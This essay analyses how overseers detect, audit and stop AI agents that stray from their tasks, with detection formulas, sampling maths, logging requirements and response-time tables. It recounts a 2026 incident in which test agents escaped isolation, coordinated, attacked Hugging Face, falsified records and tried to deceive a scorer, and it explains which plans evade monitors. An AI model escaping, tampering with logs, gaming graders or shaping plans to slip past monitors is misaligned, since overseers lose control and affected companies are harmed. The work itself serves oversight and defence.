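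It is harder to write an alert for gradual drift because no single event marks it. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, An He, Yao Wang and Haibin Zhang propose measuring "ontological trust", meaning whether a run so far is still the task the user authorised. They ask whether the agent has stayed within its role, is still pursuing the assigned goal, and has evidence in the record to support its actions. An agent can fail any of these checks while every command looks normal.

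Researchers compared ways of scoring runs in which an agent used only legitimate tools but drifted from its task. Nine measures of individual steps did poorly. The best had an AUC of 73%, meaning it ranked a drifting example above an honest one 73% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. Scores for role, goal and evidence over the whole run reached 97% to 99%. Some of this gain came from measuring something more relevant, since most of the step measures captured things like the model's uncertainty and not how a step related to the assignment. A reader who knew the assignment might do better than 73% on single steps.

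The researchers also built a monitor that updates these scores during the run. With the two larger models tested, it kept "benign coverage" at or above 95.8%, so it could still flag up to about 420 in every 10,000 honest runs. It was less reliable with agents that kept working after finishing a job, unless the record showed that the job was complete. Honest agents do this too. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high reasoning setting reached the 35-step limit 22% of the time, often because it went on exploring. A drift score is therefore more useful for choosing runs to examine than for raising alarms.

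### Auditing steps or whole runs

An auditor who can read only 5% of the material has to decide how to spread that reading across runs. One way is to read 25 random steps from every 500-step run. If the auditor recognises 60% of the bad steps they read, each bad step has a 3% chance of exposing the plan, and the chance of catching a plan with *k* bad steps is 1 − 0.97^*k*. That is 70% for a plan with 40 bad steps and 11% for a plan with 4.

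Reading 5% of runs from beginning to end takes the same amount of work as reading 5% of the steps in every run, but it catches at most 5% of bad runs, however long their plans are, because the auditor never opens the other 95%. Long plans make misbehaviour easier to catch only if the auditor samples steps from every run.

However, an auditor who reads single steps sees even less context than one who reads a record in segments, and so may recognise far fewer than 60% of bad steps.

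| Audit | 40-step plan | 4-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of steps, auditor recognises 60% of bad ones | 70% | 11% |
| 5% of steps, auditor recognises 10% of bad ones | 18% | 2% |
| 5% of whole runs | at most 5% | at most 5% |

For a 40-step plan, sampling steps is better than sampling whole runs as long as the auditor recognises more than about 2.6% of bad steps out of context. For a 4-step plan, the auditor has to recognise about a quarter of them. Both figures assume that recognition varies from step to step. If every step of a plan looks ordinary in isolation, the auditor can detect the plan by reading whole runs but not by sampling single steps.

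Reading a block of consecutive steps gives the auditor some context, but the chance of catching a plan then depends on how its steps are spread over the run. Suppose an auditor reads one of the 20 blocks in each run, each 25 steps long, and recognises 60% of the plan's steps. If a 40-step plan were spread evenly over the run, each block would contain about two of its steps, and the auditor would catch it 84% of the time. If the agent took the same 40 steps in a row, they would fall in only two or three blocks, and the chance would be 13% at most. A safer method is to draw single steps at random and let the auditor look up the assignment and any earlier steps that involve the same file or account. This takes longer per step, so the sample has to be smaller.

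The events that made poor alarms can still help an auditor choose which steps to read. Suppose that refusals, out-of-scope access and similar events make up 50 of a run's 500 steps, and that two steps of a 4-step plan are among them. An auditor who reads 15 of those 50 steps and 10 of the other 450 has about a 35% chance of catching the plan, three times the chance from a random sample of 25. If the plan avoids these events, the chance falls to 5%. Some of the sample should therefore stay random, and the agent should not be able to predict which steps it will include.

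Combining different kinds of evidence also reduces false alarms, though perhaps not by much. Ben Salem's main detector looked for unusual searching on a computer and wrongly flagged 1.12% of honest activity. Checking its alerts against whether the user had touched a decoy lowered this to 0.77%.

An automated auditor could read far more than 5%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that its automatic reviewer blocked actions at a steady rate regardless of session length. This is some evidence that the reviewer doesn't get worse over long sessions, but a steady block rate doesn't show steady accuracy, and some monitors do get worse on long records. People still have to audit a sample of what the automated auditor passed.

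Financial auditors have a rule for deciding how large such a sample should be when a single serious case would matter. In discovery sampling, they choose a sample large enough that, if bad items were more common than some tolerable rate *p*, at least one would probably turn up. For confidence *C*, the number of items is:

ln(1 − *C*)/ln(1 − *p*)

At 95% confidence, this gives 59 clean runs for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%, the same sample sizes as in the earlier tests of monitors. If the auditor would recognise only 80% of bad runs, the 1% limit requires about 373. Even if all 299 runs sampled from a set of 10,000 are clean, the set could still contain almost 100 bad ones. Discovery sampling can therefore show that misbehaviour isn't routine, but it can't clear any particular run that the auditor didn't read.

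The same reasoning applies to the steps within one suspicious run. An auditor who recognises 60% of the bad steps they read has to read about 60 steps of a 500-step record to have a 95% chance of exposing a 40-step plan. For a 4-step plan, they have to read about 440 steps, so they might as well read the whole record.

### What records must contain

All these calculations assume that the log is complete and accurate. A log that omits a random fifth of steps still records about 32 steps of a 40-step plan, but it records none of a 4-step plan that an agent carries out entirely through an unlogged tool.

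Such gaps are easy to create by accident. Qu and colleagues found that shell logs missed some activity because coding agents have built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files that don't go through the shell. They also logged the agent's own tool calls and compared the files before and after each run. Zhang and colleagues combined records from the agent's side with records from the services it used. Where the two sources disagree, the auditor has a reason to look more closely.

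A usable record should include:

- the assignment, with the written boundaries and permissions in force at the time
- every call with its full arguments and result, including failures and automatic retries
- every refusal, the reason for it and any approval that followed
- the identity of the agent and the run, with a time and a sequence number for each step
- any changes to files or other data, as the affected system recorded them
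- the agent's visible reasoning, stored separately from its actions

The list of decoys should be kept separately, where the agent can't read it and learn what to avoid. Passwords and other secrets should not appear in the record in readable form. Ghifiardi's system, for example, removed the password from an alert before passing the alert on.

The tools or the systems around them should write the record and store it where the agent has no write permission. If the agent can edit its own record, a longer plan doesn't make misbehaviour easier to detect, because the agent can delete the extra entries. Arora called this a real weak point, and agents did try to alter their records in the Hugging Face incident.

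Somebody or something else could still change a log that is stored separately. Ghifiardi used a hash chain, in which each entry carries a short digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the entries after it. But Ghifiardi points out that the fingerprints were unsigned, so anyone able to replace the entire log could recalculate them all. Signing entries with a key the agent cannot reach, or regularly copying the latest fingerprint to a system under someone else's control, removes most of that risk. Sequence numbers help expose missing entries, and an overseer should investigate an unexplained break in the sequence as seriously as a touched decoy.

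## Acting on an alert before the plan is finished

An alert prevents harm only if somebody acts on it in time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the attack, but the company never paused its agents for more than a few days in response.

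### Signals and responses at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards, so as to measure everything the models could do, and intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with each other. About 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged messages on a shared server, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In its own technical report, OpenAI gives this sequence of signals and responses:

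| Date (2026) | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the server as a message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool detects a scan of the research network, and staff trace it to ExploitGym agents and the message board | On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
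| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic, and responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the server offline, rebuilds it and resumes cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
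| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI's network | OpenAI investigates and stops the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, links the two incidents and blocks the evaluation |

The agents' plan was long and clumsy, and it produced the kind of evidence that the intruder's dilemma predicts. The clearest example is the outage, which the agents caused by mistakenly overloading a server they relied on. They gained nothing from it, and it led responders straight to the compromise. An agent that needed only a few quiet steps might have given OpenAI none of these warnings.

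On 27 June the responders had found the right explanation, but OpenAI's report doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises the report for including none of the employees' reasoning. One plausible reason for the staff's judgement is that scanning a network looks normal during a hacking test. A written list of the machines each agent was allowed to attack would have made the scan easier to judge.

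The responders' findings from June also did not reach the people who needed them in July. OpenAI says that during the repairs of 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI treated the July compromise as a server fault and fixed the server. Agents were on the internet again on 8 July, the day after the evaluations resumed. By contrast, Lockheed Martin's team recognised the third malicious email in 2009 because it still had the details of the second.

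All three alerts from OpenAI's security tools and monitoring systems came on a weekend, as did the most active part of the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security signals and looks for connections between them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day.

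Chance contact between the companies helped reveal OpenAI's role in the attack. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. An overseer can shorten such delays by checking its own agents' records whenever another organisation reports an attack by AI agents.

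### What an hour of delay costs

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to their technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The actions ran from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July; skybrian also quotes these times in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That averages about 160 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds. At this rate, attackers could take about 80 more actions during a half-hour delay and about 1,300 during an eight-hour night.

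According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, investigators reconstructed 1,135 actions by the agents on Friday 10 July and 7,677 on Saturday 11 July, or about 47 and 320 an hour. An hour's delay in responding therefore allowed nearly seven times as many actions on Saturday as on Friday. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server on Saturday afternoon and had administrator access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A responder who saw the first sign and waited until Sunday morning would have been too late to prevent that.

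These figures are for many agents combined, and no single one had to work that fast. Because hundreds of agents shared their discoveries, stopping one would have made little difference, but stopping many at once could have made a large one. Many of the agents' runs ended together around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and the agents took about half as many actions that day as the day before. METR thinks the agents' failure to find what they were looking for also contributed to the fall.

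For a single agent, the overseer can add delay to the detection formula. Suppose the agent takes *d* more steps of its plan between the alert and the moment it stops, and the harm is complete at the last step. Only an alert within the first *k* − *d* − 1 steps then comes in time, so the chance of stopping the plan is:

1 − [(1 − *u*)(1 − *ev*)]^(*k* − *d* − 1)

If *k* − *d* − 1 is zero or less, the chance is zero. The table uses the earlier values (*u* = 1%, *e* = 2%, *v* = 50%) and assumes that each step takes 30 seconds and the agent does nothing else between steps.

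| Delay after the alert | Steps taken meanwhile | 4-step plan stopped | 40-step plan stopped | 200-step plan stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6% | 54% | 98% |
| 5 minutes | 10 | 0% | 44% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 30 | 0% | 17% | 97% |
| 30 minutes | 60 | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 120 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

A long plan gives the overseer more chances to detect it and more time to respond. The 200-step plan lasts 100 minutes, so even a half-hour delay matters little. The 40-step plan lasts 20 minutes, so a monitor that catches it 55% of the time can't help stop it if people take half an hour to respond. The 4-step plan lasts two minutes, so the only realistic way to stop it is to check each action before the agent carries it out.

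The time available to act also depends on how the agent spaces out its plan. If it spread the 40 steps evenly through a 500-step job, it would take only about five of them during a half-hour delay, and the overseer's chance of stopping it would be about 50% instead of zero. Ordinary work between suspicious steps makes the plan harder for a sequential test to detect, but it gives people more time to act if an alert comes.

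A late response can still help when harm builds up gradually. Hugging Face's attackers kept collecting credentials and private data for two days after they got in, so cutting off their access on the first evening would have prevented much of the loss. If the harm comes from one irreversible final action, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset, a response helps only if it comes before that action.

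### How quickly overseers respond

Response time is the time it takes for a monitor to read the suspicious step, the alert to reach a person, that person to decide what to do, and the agent to stop. OpenAI has set targets for the first three since the attack.

For its most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents, OpenAI's monitors check the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up memory. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that the company is moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between checks. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags a concern, according to its technical report. Responders to the most severe alerts then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

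If each stage took its full 30 minutes, the agent would have an hour and a half. That is enough time for about 245 actions at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, or 480 at Saturday's pace. In the example with 30-second steps, the agent would take 180 steps after the suspicious one, and the chance of stopping the 200-step plan would fall to 32%. The total should usually be shorter, because the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, but three limits that each sound strict can still add up to a slow response.

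OpenAI has published times for one real case that went much faster. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, according to ANI's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The published times stop at the start of the review, so they don't show how long the agent kept working.

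| Case | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Network scan at OpenAI | From the alert to the end of the ExploitGym runs | About 23 days, with a short break for repairs |
| Attack on Hugging Face | From the first leak of internal data to the last recovered action | About 58 hours |
| OpenAI's discovery of the attack | From the last recovered action to OpenAI's next alert | About 6 days |
| September escape | From the escape to the start of human review | At most 18 minutes |

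The difference between the first and last rows is encouraging, but one fast response is weak evidence. A company can measure its response time only for incidents it notices, so these figures leave out any escape its monitors missed.

Making the agents stop is the last part of the response, and it can take longer than all the others. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after it investigated the alert of 19 July. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down another saved version from the same family. An overseer with an up-to-date list of where each model was running could have found and shut down that version sooner.

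Emergency controls can also fail. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, has described a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. OpenAI is building a tool that would let responders halt evaluations by type of agent, task or workload, but an overseer shouldn't count on such a tool to work within minutes until responders have used it on running agents.

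### Whether OpenAI's production safeguards would have caught the attack

OpenAI says the safeguards in its customer products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe. Its report supports this with several tests, which help answer different questions.

OpenAI says the filters that detect dangerous hacking requests and output would have flagged the agents' high-risk output during ExploitGym. This is plausible, but ExploitGym requires every agent to write working exploits, so the filters should flag honest attempts as well. They might have prevented the attack by blocking the whole test, but staff could not have used them to identify which agents had strayed from their assignment.

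Another test measured how often models attacked systems outside their assignment. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when OpenAI gave the models its production instructions and software. This result concerns prevention, so an overseer can't use it to estimate the chance of detecting an agent that still attacks those systems.

The most relevant test for detection used "auto-review", in which a second model checks actions that need special permission. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. If a reviewer had an independent 50% chance of flagging each dangerous action, it would catch even a plan with four such actions 94% of the time. But OpenAI selected the runs from an incident it already knew about, and it doesn't report how many it tested or the false-alarm rate.

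OpenAI has also replayed the incident with the monitors it now uses, which read agents' reasoning and actions. The August report says these monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to ANI, the alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, also discusses tests on recorded incidents.

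The figure of 30 hours depends on what counts as the escape. OpenAI's table of events lists the agents' first successful contact with the internet after the server repairs at 00:06 on 8 July, about 76 hours before a Hugging Face server first returned internal data to them. OpenAI may therefore have counted from a later, more serious escape, in which case the agents had already been online without permission for some time when the replayed alert came.

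The replay is also an easy test, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to the same incident. It shows that the monitors can now recognise a repeat of this attack, but it is much weaker evidence that they would recognise a different one. Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that OpenAI carried out the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. METR did not check the claim either, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

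The clearest lesson from the tests is that monitors can only detect misbehaviour in the runs they cover. OpenAI had monitors for misaligned behaviour in July but was not running them on these evaluations, so *u* and *v* were zero for those monitors, however accurate they were elsewhere. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) that involves a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship.

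A replay can't show what people would have done with the alert. OpenAI says it believes the warning would have given its responders time to intervene. But responders also had time after 27 June, when the attack was still two weeks away and they already understood much of what the agents were doing.

### Reconstructing an attack from its records

After an alert, somebody has to work out what the agent did, and a long record makes this slow and expensive. The three-person METR and Redwood team spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of single runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They used about $400,000 in API credits for access to AI models, or roughly $300 per transcript.

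Nobody could have read so much text in six days, so the team gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". One automated search for signs of tampering missed several cases that the team found in other ways. METR reports that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI supplied fuller data twice after the team pointed out gaps, but a small share of the agents' activity was still missing at the end.

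Hugging Face needed less detail and got it sooner. It used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. To decide what to shut down and which passwords to replace, its responders only needed to know which machines the attackers had reached, which credentials they had taken and which of their actions were decoys.

Hugging Face could have done this analysis sooner. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The company recommends having such a model tested and ready before an incident. Running the model in-house also keeps stolen credentials inside the organisation.

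Hugging Face investigated using only the actions in its own logs, and believed the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR, which also investigated, could read the agents' reasoning as well, and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Responders could cut off access without settling the motive, but OpenAI needed to know it because other agents facing the same scorer might try the same thing.

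### Searching old records after an alert

OpenAI says it also used its latest research techniques to search millions of earlier runs for similar misbehaviour, examining the agents' reasoning, actions and final output. In training runs that contributed to the main model behind the attack, it found that agents increasingly cheated on tasks and explored systems they had no permission to use. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level during one of these runs, but serious cases, such as sharing data, became much more common.

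The event table in the same report shows that agents first wrote a file to the shared server on 20 April and posted the first request for help on 12 May, more than six weeks before the alert of 27 June. A search for similar messages on the day of the alert could have shown responders that the scan was part of a pattern. Such a search is the retrospective security analysis that Bejtlich recommended, and it is most useful when responders run it immediately after each serious alert.

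OpenAI's report doesn't give the cost of its review. At METR's rate of $300 a transcript, reviewing a million runs would cost $300 million, so OpenAI must have spent far less on each one. An overseer with a smaller budget can start with a cheap search of every record for one sign, such as messages between agents, then examine the matches closely. Discovery sampling with a 1% limit and 95% confidence takes 299 runs, which would cost about $90,000 to review at METR's rate. METR's team was investigating a complex attack, so checking an ordinary run should cost much less.

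Sampling can also continue between incidents. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI first screens a model's internal activity for worrying patterns, then sends a random 5% of the traffic that passes this screen to a second reviewer. The sample lets OpenAI estimate what the first screen misses, though not what the second reviewer misses.

### Who may stop a run, and on what signal

On 27 June the evaluation continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders to a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule would have required a pause in June if that alert had counted as severe, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

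The case for such a rule depends on how much harm a needless stop does. Suppose that 1 alert in 180 is real, as in the earlier example. Stopping on every alert is then worthwhile if one justified stop prevents more than about 180 times the harm that one needless stop causes. An overseer who can reduce the harm from needless stops can therefore act on weaker evidence.

Pausing a run after each alert takes up little of the agents' working time. In the earlier example, 10,000 runs of 500 steps produced about 100 false alerts. At 30 seconds a step, those runs take about 41,700 hours in total. Pausing for half an hour after each alert would take about 50 hours, or 0.1% of that time. The reviewers' time matters more, and it also comes to 50 hours if each alert takes half an hour to review. If nobody is on duty at night and each pause lasts eight hours, the agents lose about 2% of their time, which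 many overseers could still accept.

Stopping a whole research programme is far more disruptive. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. After the September escape, the company paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. No company could do that for every alert if only 1 in 180 were real. Staff may also hesitate to call a stop if they expect it to be this disruptive, so they need smaller options.

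The choice of stop can follow the strength of the signal. One workable arrangement would be:

| Signal | Stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One alert from a monitor | Pause that run and save its state | The monitoring system, automatically |
| A touched tripwire, or an alert that staff can't explain within 30 minutes | Pause every run on the same task or with access to the same shared systems | The on-call responder |
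| Confirmed access outside the assignment | Stop every tool-using run of that model, revoke its credentials and search old records | The head of incident response |

The middle level would have mattered most in the Hugging Face case. The agents shared a server, messages and stolen credentials, so pausing only the run that triggered an alert would have let the others continue. Revoking credentials matters because agents can leave programs on other machines that keep running after the agents stop.

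Pausing an agent automatically avoids the wait for a person, and OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answers a page. But every false alarm then interrupts honest work. Pausing is therefore safer than ending a run, because the agent can resume from the same point if the alert was false. Some jobs can't be paused partway, such as an update to a live database, so the overseer needs to decide in advance where the agent can safely stop.

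Responders also need authority to stop the agent without first asking the team whose work this would delay. That team has deadlines to meet and can easily explain away odd behaviour, especially when the job is a hacking test. Its knowledge is still useful for deciding whether to resume.

An overseer can check whether these arrangements work by planting a harmless test signal at unannounced times, including nights and weekends, and measuring how long it takes until every affected agent has stopped. This time is the delay to use in the formula for stopping a plan, and it includes the time people spend deciding whose job it is to act.

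## Reassessing the advantage as agents grow reliable or need fewer actions

The detection and response times an overseer has measured for one agent may not hold for its successor, which may make mistakes less often or need fewer steps to do the same harm. These two changes affect the overseer very differently.

### Fewer slips compared with fewer steps

In the running example, the monitor flags 1% of necessary steps (*u*) and 50% of slips (*v*), and the agent slips on 2% of steps (*e*). The detection formula gives a 55% chance of catching a 40-step plan. If a new agent slips on only 0.2% of steps, the chance falls to 36%. Even if the agent never slipped, the chance would still be 33%, because the monitor could flag any of the 40 necessary steps. If the agent still slips on 2% of steps but needs only 4 steps, the chance falls to 8%.

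A tenfold cut in plan length therefore reduces the overseer's advantage much more than a tenfold cut in slips. No values of *u*, *e* and *v* reverse this, because cutting the number of steps tenfold also cuts the number of slips tenfold. The two cuts reduce the advantage equally only if the monitor never flags a necessary step. Plan length may fall more slowly than slips do, so the table also shows a plan cut only by half.

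| Monitor and agent | 40-step plan now | Slips cut tenfold | Plan halved | Plan cut to 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = 1%, *e* = 2%, *v* = 50% | 55% | 36% | 33% | 8% |
| *u* = 1%, *e* = 2%, *v* = 5% | 36% | 33% | 20% | 4% |
| *u* = 0.1%, *e* = 2%, *v* = 50% | 36% | 8% | 20% | 4% |
| *u* = 1%, *e* = 20%, *v* = 50% | 99% | 55% | 90% | 37% |

In the first two rows, halving the plan's length reduces detection more than cutting slips tenfold. The reverse is true when *ev* is more than about 1.25 times *u*, so that slips supply clearly more of the evidence than necessary steps do. This can happen because the monitor hardly ever recognises the necessary steps, as in the third row, or because the agent is very clumsy, as in the fourth. If *ev* is more than about nine times *u*, eliminating slips reduces detection more than even cutting the plan to a tenth of its length. The clumsy agent would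 be harder to catch if it stopped slipping altogether (33%) than if its plan shrank to 4 steps (37%).

The second row is probably the most realistic, because a usable monitor has to ignore most slips. An overseer with such a monitor would lose little of the detection advantage if agents made fewer slips, but much of it if their plans got shorter.

### How fast agents are becoming reliable

METR's 80% time horizon is a better guide to reliability than its 50% horizon, and the two don't always move together. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* pointed out. The 80% figure has since risen a lot. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated from METR's results that it had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every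 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

If each doubling of an agent's time horizon halves its failure rate per hour of work, as Ord's half-life model implies, a tenfold fall in that rate would take about 14 months. If slips fell equally fast, an agent that slips on 2% of steps today would have a successor that slips on 0.2% by then.

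METR's individual estimates are too uncertain to date such a change precisely. Its 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new suite in January, its estimates for the 14 models it retested, out of 33 it had measured, changed, though generally within the earlier margins of error.

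METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their account *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and added, also in the title, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Those figures are third-hand but close to the earlier trend.

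Agents have improved more slowly in everyday research work at OpenAI. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. Under the half-life model, this means the failure rate per hour fell by almost half in seven months. At that pace, a tenfold fall would take about two years. In October, success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

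The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. He estimates from Google's and OpenAI's own data that the 80% horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was about four hours. Naam attributes part of the gap to benchmarks using tasks that a program can score, which favours tidy problems over messy ones.

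A harmful plan could resemble either a benchmark task or an ordinary job. Copying a set of files has a clear finish, like a benchmark task, but the agent has to do it in a real system, with the oddities that make ordinary jobs difficult. An overseer who relies on an agent's slips to detect misbehaviour should plan for the faster trend, because expecting too many slips would create a false sense of security.

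### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI has tested agents on a task closer to a long harmful plan, a simulated attack on a company's network called "The Last Ones". AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. A newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview later finished 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

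If every step were equally likely to fail and one failure ended the run, a 30% success rate would mean a failure rate of 3.7% per step, because 0.963^32 is about 0.30. A 60% success rate would mean 1.6% per step. Each version had only ten runs, so the 95% confidence intervals for these failure rates are wide, about 1.3% to 8.1% for the first version and 0.4% to 4.1% for the second. Two equally good versions, run ten times each, would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time.

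Neither rate can substitute for *e*. AISI's steps are attack stages that would each take a person more than half an hour on average, whereas a step in an agent's record is a single action. AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens, or about 3 million per stage. That is enough for many commands and retries, so an agent could make dozens of mistakes and still complete the stage.

The failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per milestone. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores progress by milestone. The same success rates give failure rates of 12.5% and 5.5% per milestone. The stages probably also differ in difficulty. An agent that averaged 16 steps with an equal chance of failure at each should finish about one run in five, but Opus 4.6 finished none, possibly because a few hard stages kept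 stopping it.

A larger token budget would probably have raised the success rates without any change in the models. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and found that each tenfold increase in computing effort added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. An agent that succeeds by working longer leaves a longer record than one that succeeds at the first attempt, although both can score the same on the range.

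The range had no active defenders, and the agents were not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. The success rates therefore show how far an agent can get when nobody responds, but they can't be used to estimate how often a defender would notice it. An agent that had to avoid alerts might also finish less often. AISI says it is adding active monitoring and real-time incident response to future ranges, which RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for.

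Tests on a wider set of simulated networks suggest that agents still struggle with long attacks. *RangeFactory* (2026) generated 1,148 test networks from 287 distinct attack chains and found that agents broke into a first machine substantially more often than they continued through several. Each attempt that stalls midway gives an overseer evidence of the plan, even though the plan never succeeded.

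The state of the environment can shorten a plan. RAND's researchers saw one AI model build on the progress a different model had made in a target system, which saved it time and money. An agent may need far fewer steps to attack a system that nobody has fully repaired after an earlier incident, so an overseer should measure plan length on the system as it is now.

### Whether better agents still leave evidence

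More capable agents may attempt more ambitious plans. If the slip rate falls from 2% to 0.2% while the plan grows from 40 steps to 400, the expected number of slips stays at 0.8, but the chance of detection rises from 55% to 99% because there are ten times as many necessary steps. However capable an agent became, it would by definition fail half its attempts if it always worked at its 50% horizon.

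This shouldn't reassure an overseer, because serious harm doesn't always require the longest plan the agent can manage. The improved agent can still carry out the old 40-step plan, now with fewer errors. The overseer needs to judge how likely detection is for the shortest plan that would do serious harm, and that plan doesn't get longer when the agent improves.

A better argument is that much of the improvement may come from agents recovering from their errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributed the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. As the retry calculation showed, an agent that recovers from its errors can finish nearly every plan and still leave failed attempts in the record. Slips may therefore take longer than the estimated 14 months to fall tenfold. TechRadar's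 *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work agents appear to have finished can also contain mistakes that people have to correct, so a rising completion rate may hide errors that the agent never noticed.

These trends don't show how much agents improved by recovering from slips and how much by making fewer of them. An overseer can find out by counting failed calls in successful runs of the old and new agents on the same tasks. If the new agent finishes more often but makes as many failed calls per successful run, recovery explains most of its progress, and the overseer still has the evidence that slips provide.

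Monitors also improve, often because developers build them from the same models as the agents. In the example, doubling *u* from 1% to 2% would more than offset a tenfold fall in slips, raising the chance of catching the 40-step plan to 57%, slightly above the original 55%. For a 4-step plan, *u* would have to rise to about 17% to restore the original chance. Monitors can plausibly improve enough to offset more reliable agents, but offsetting shorter plans would take a much larger improvement.

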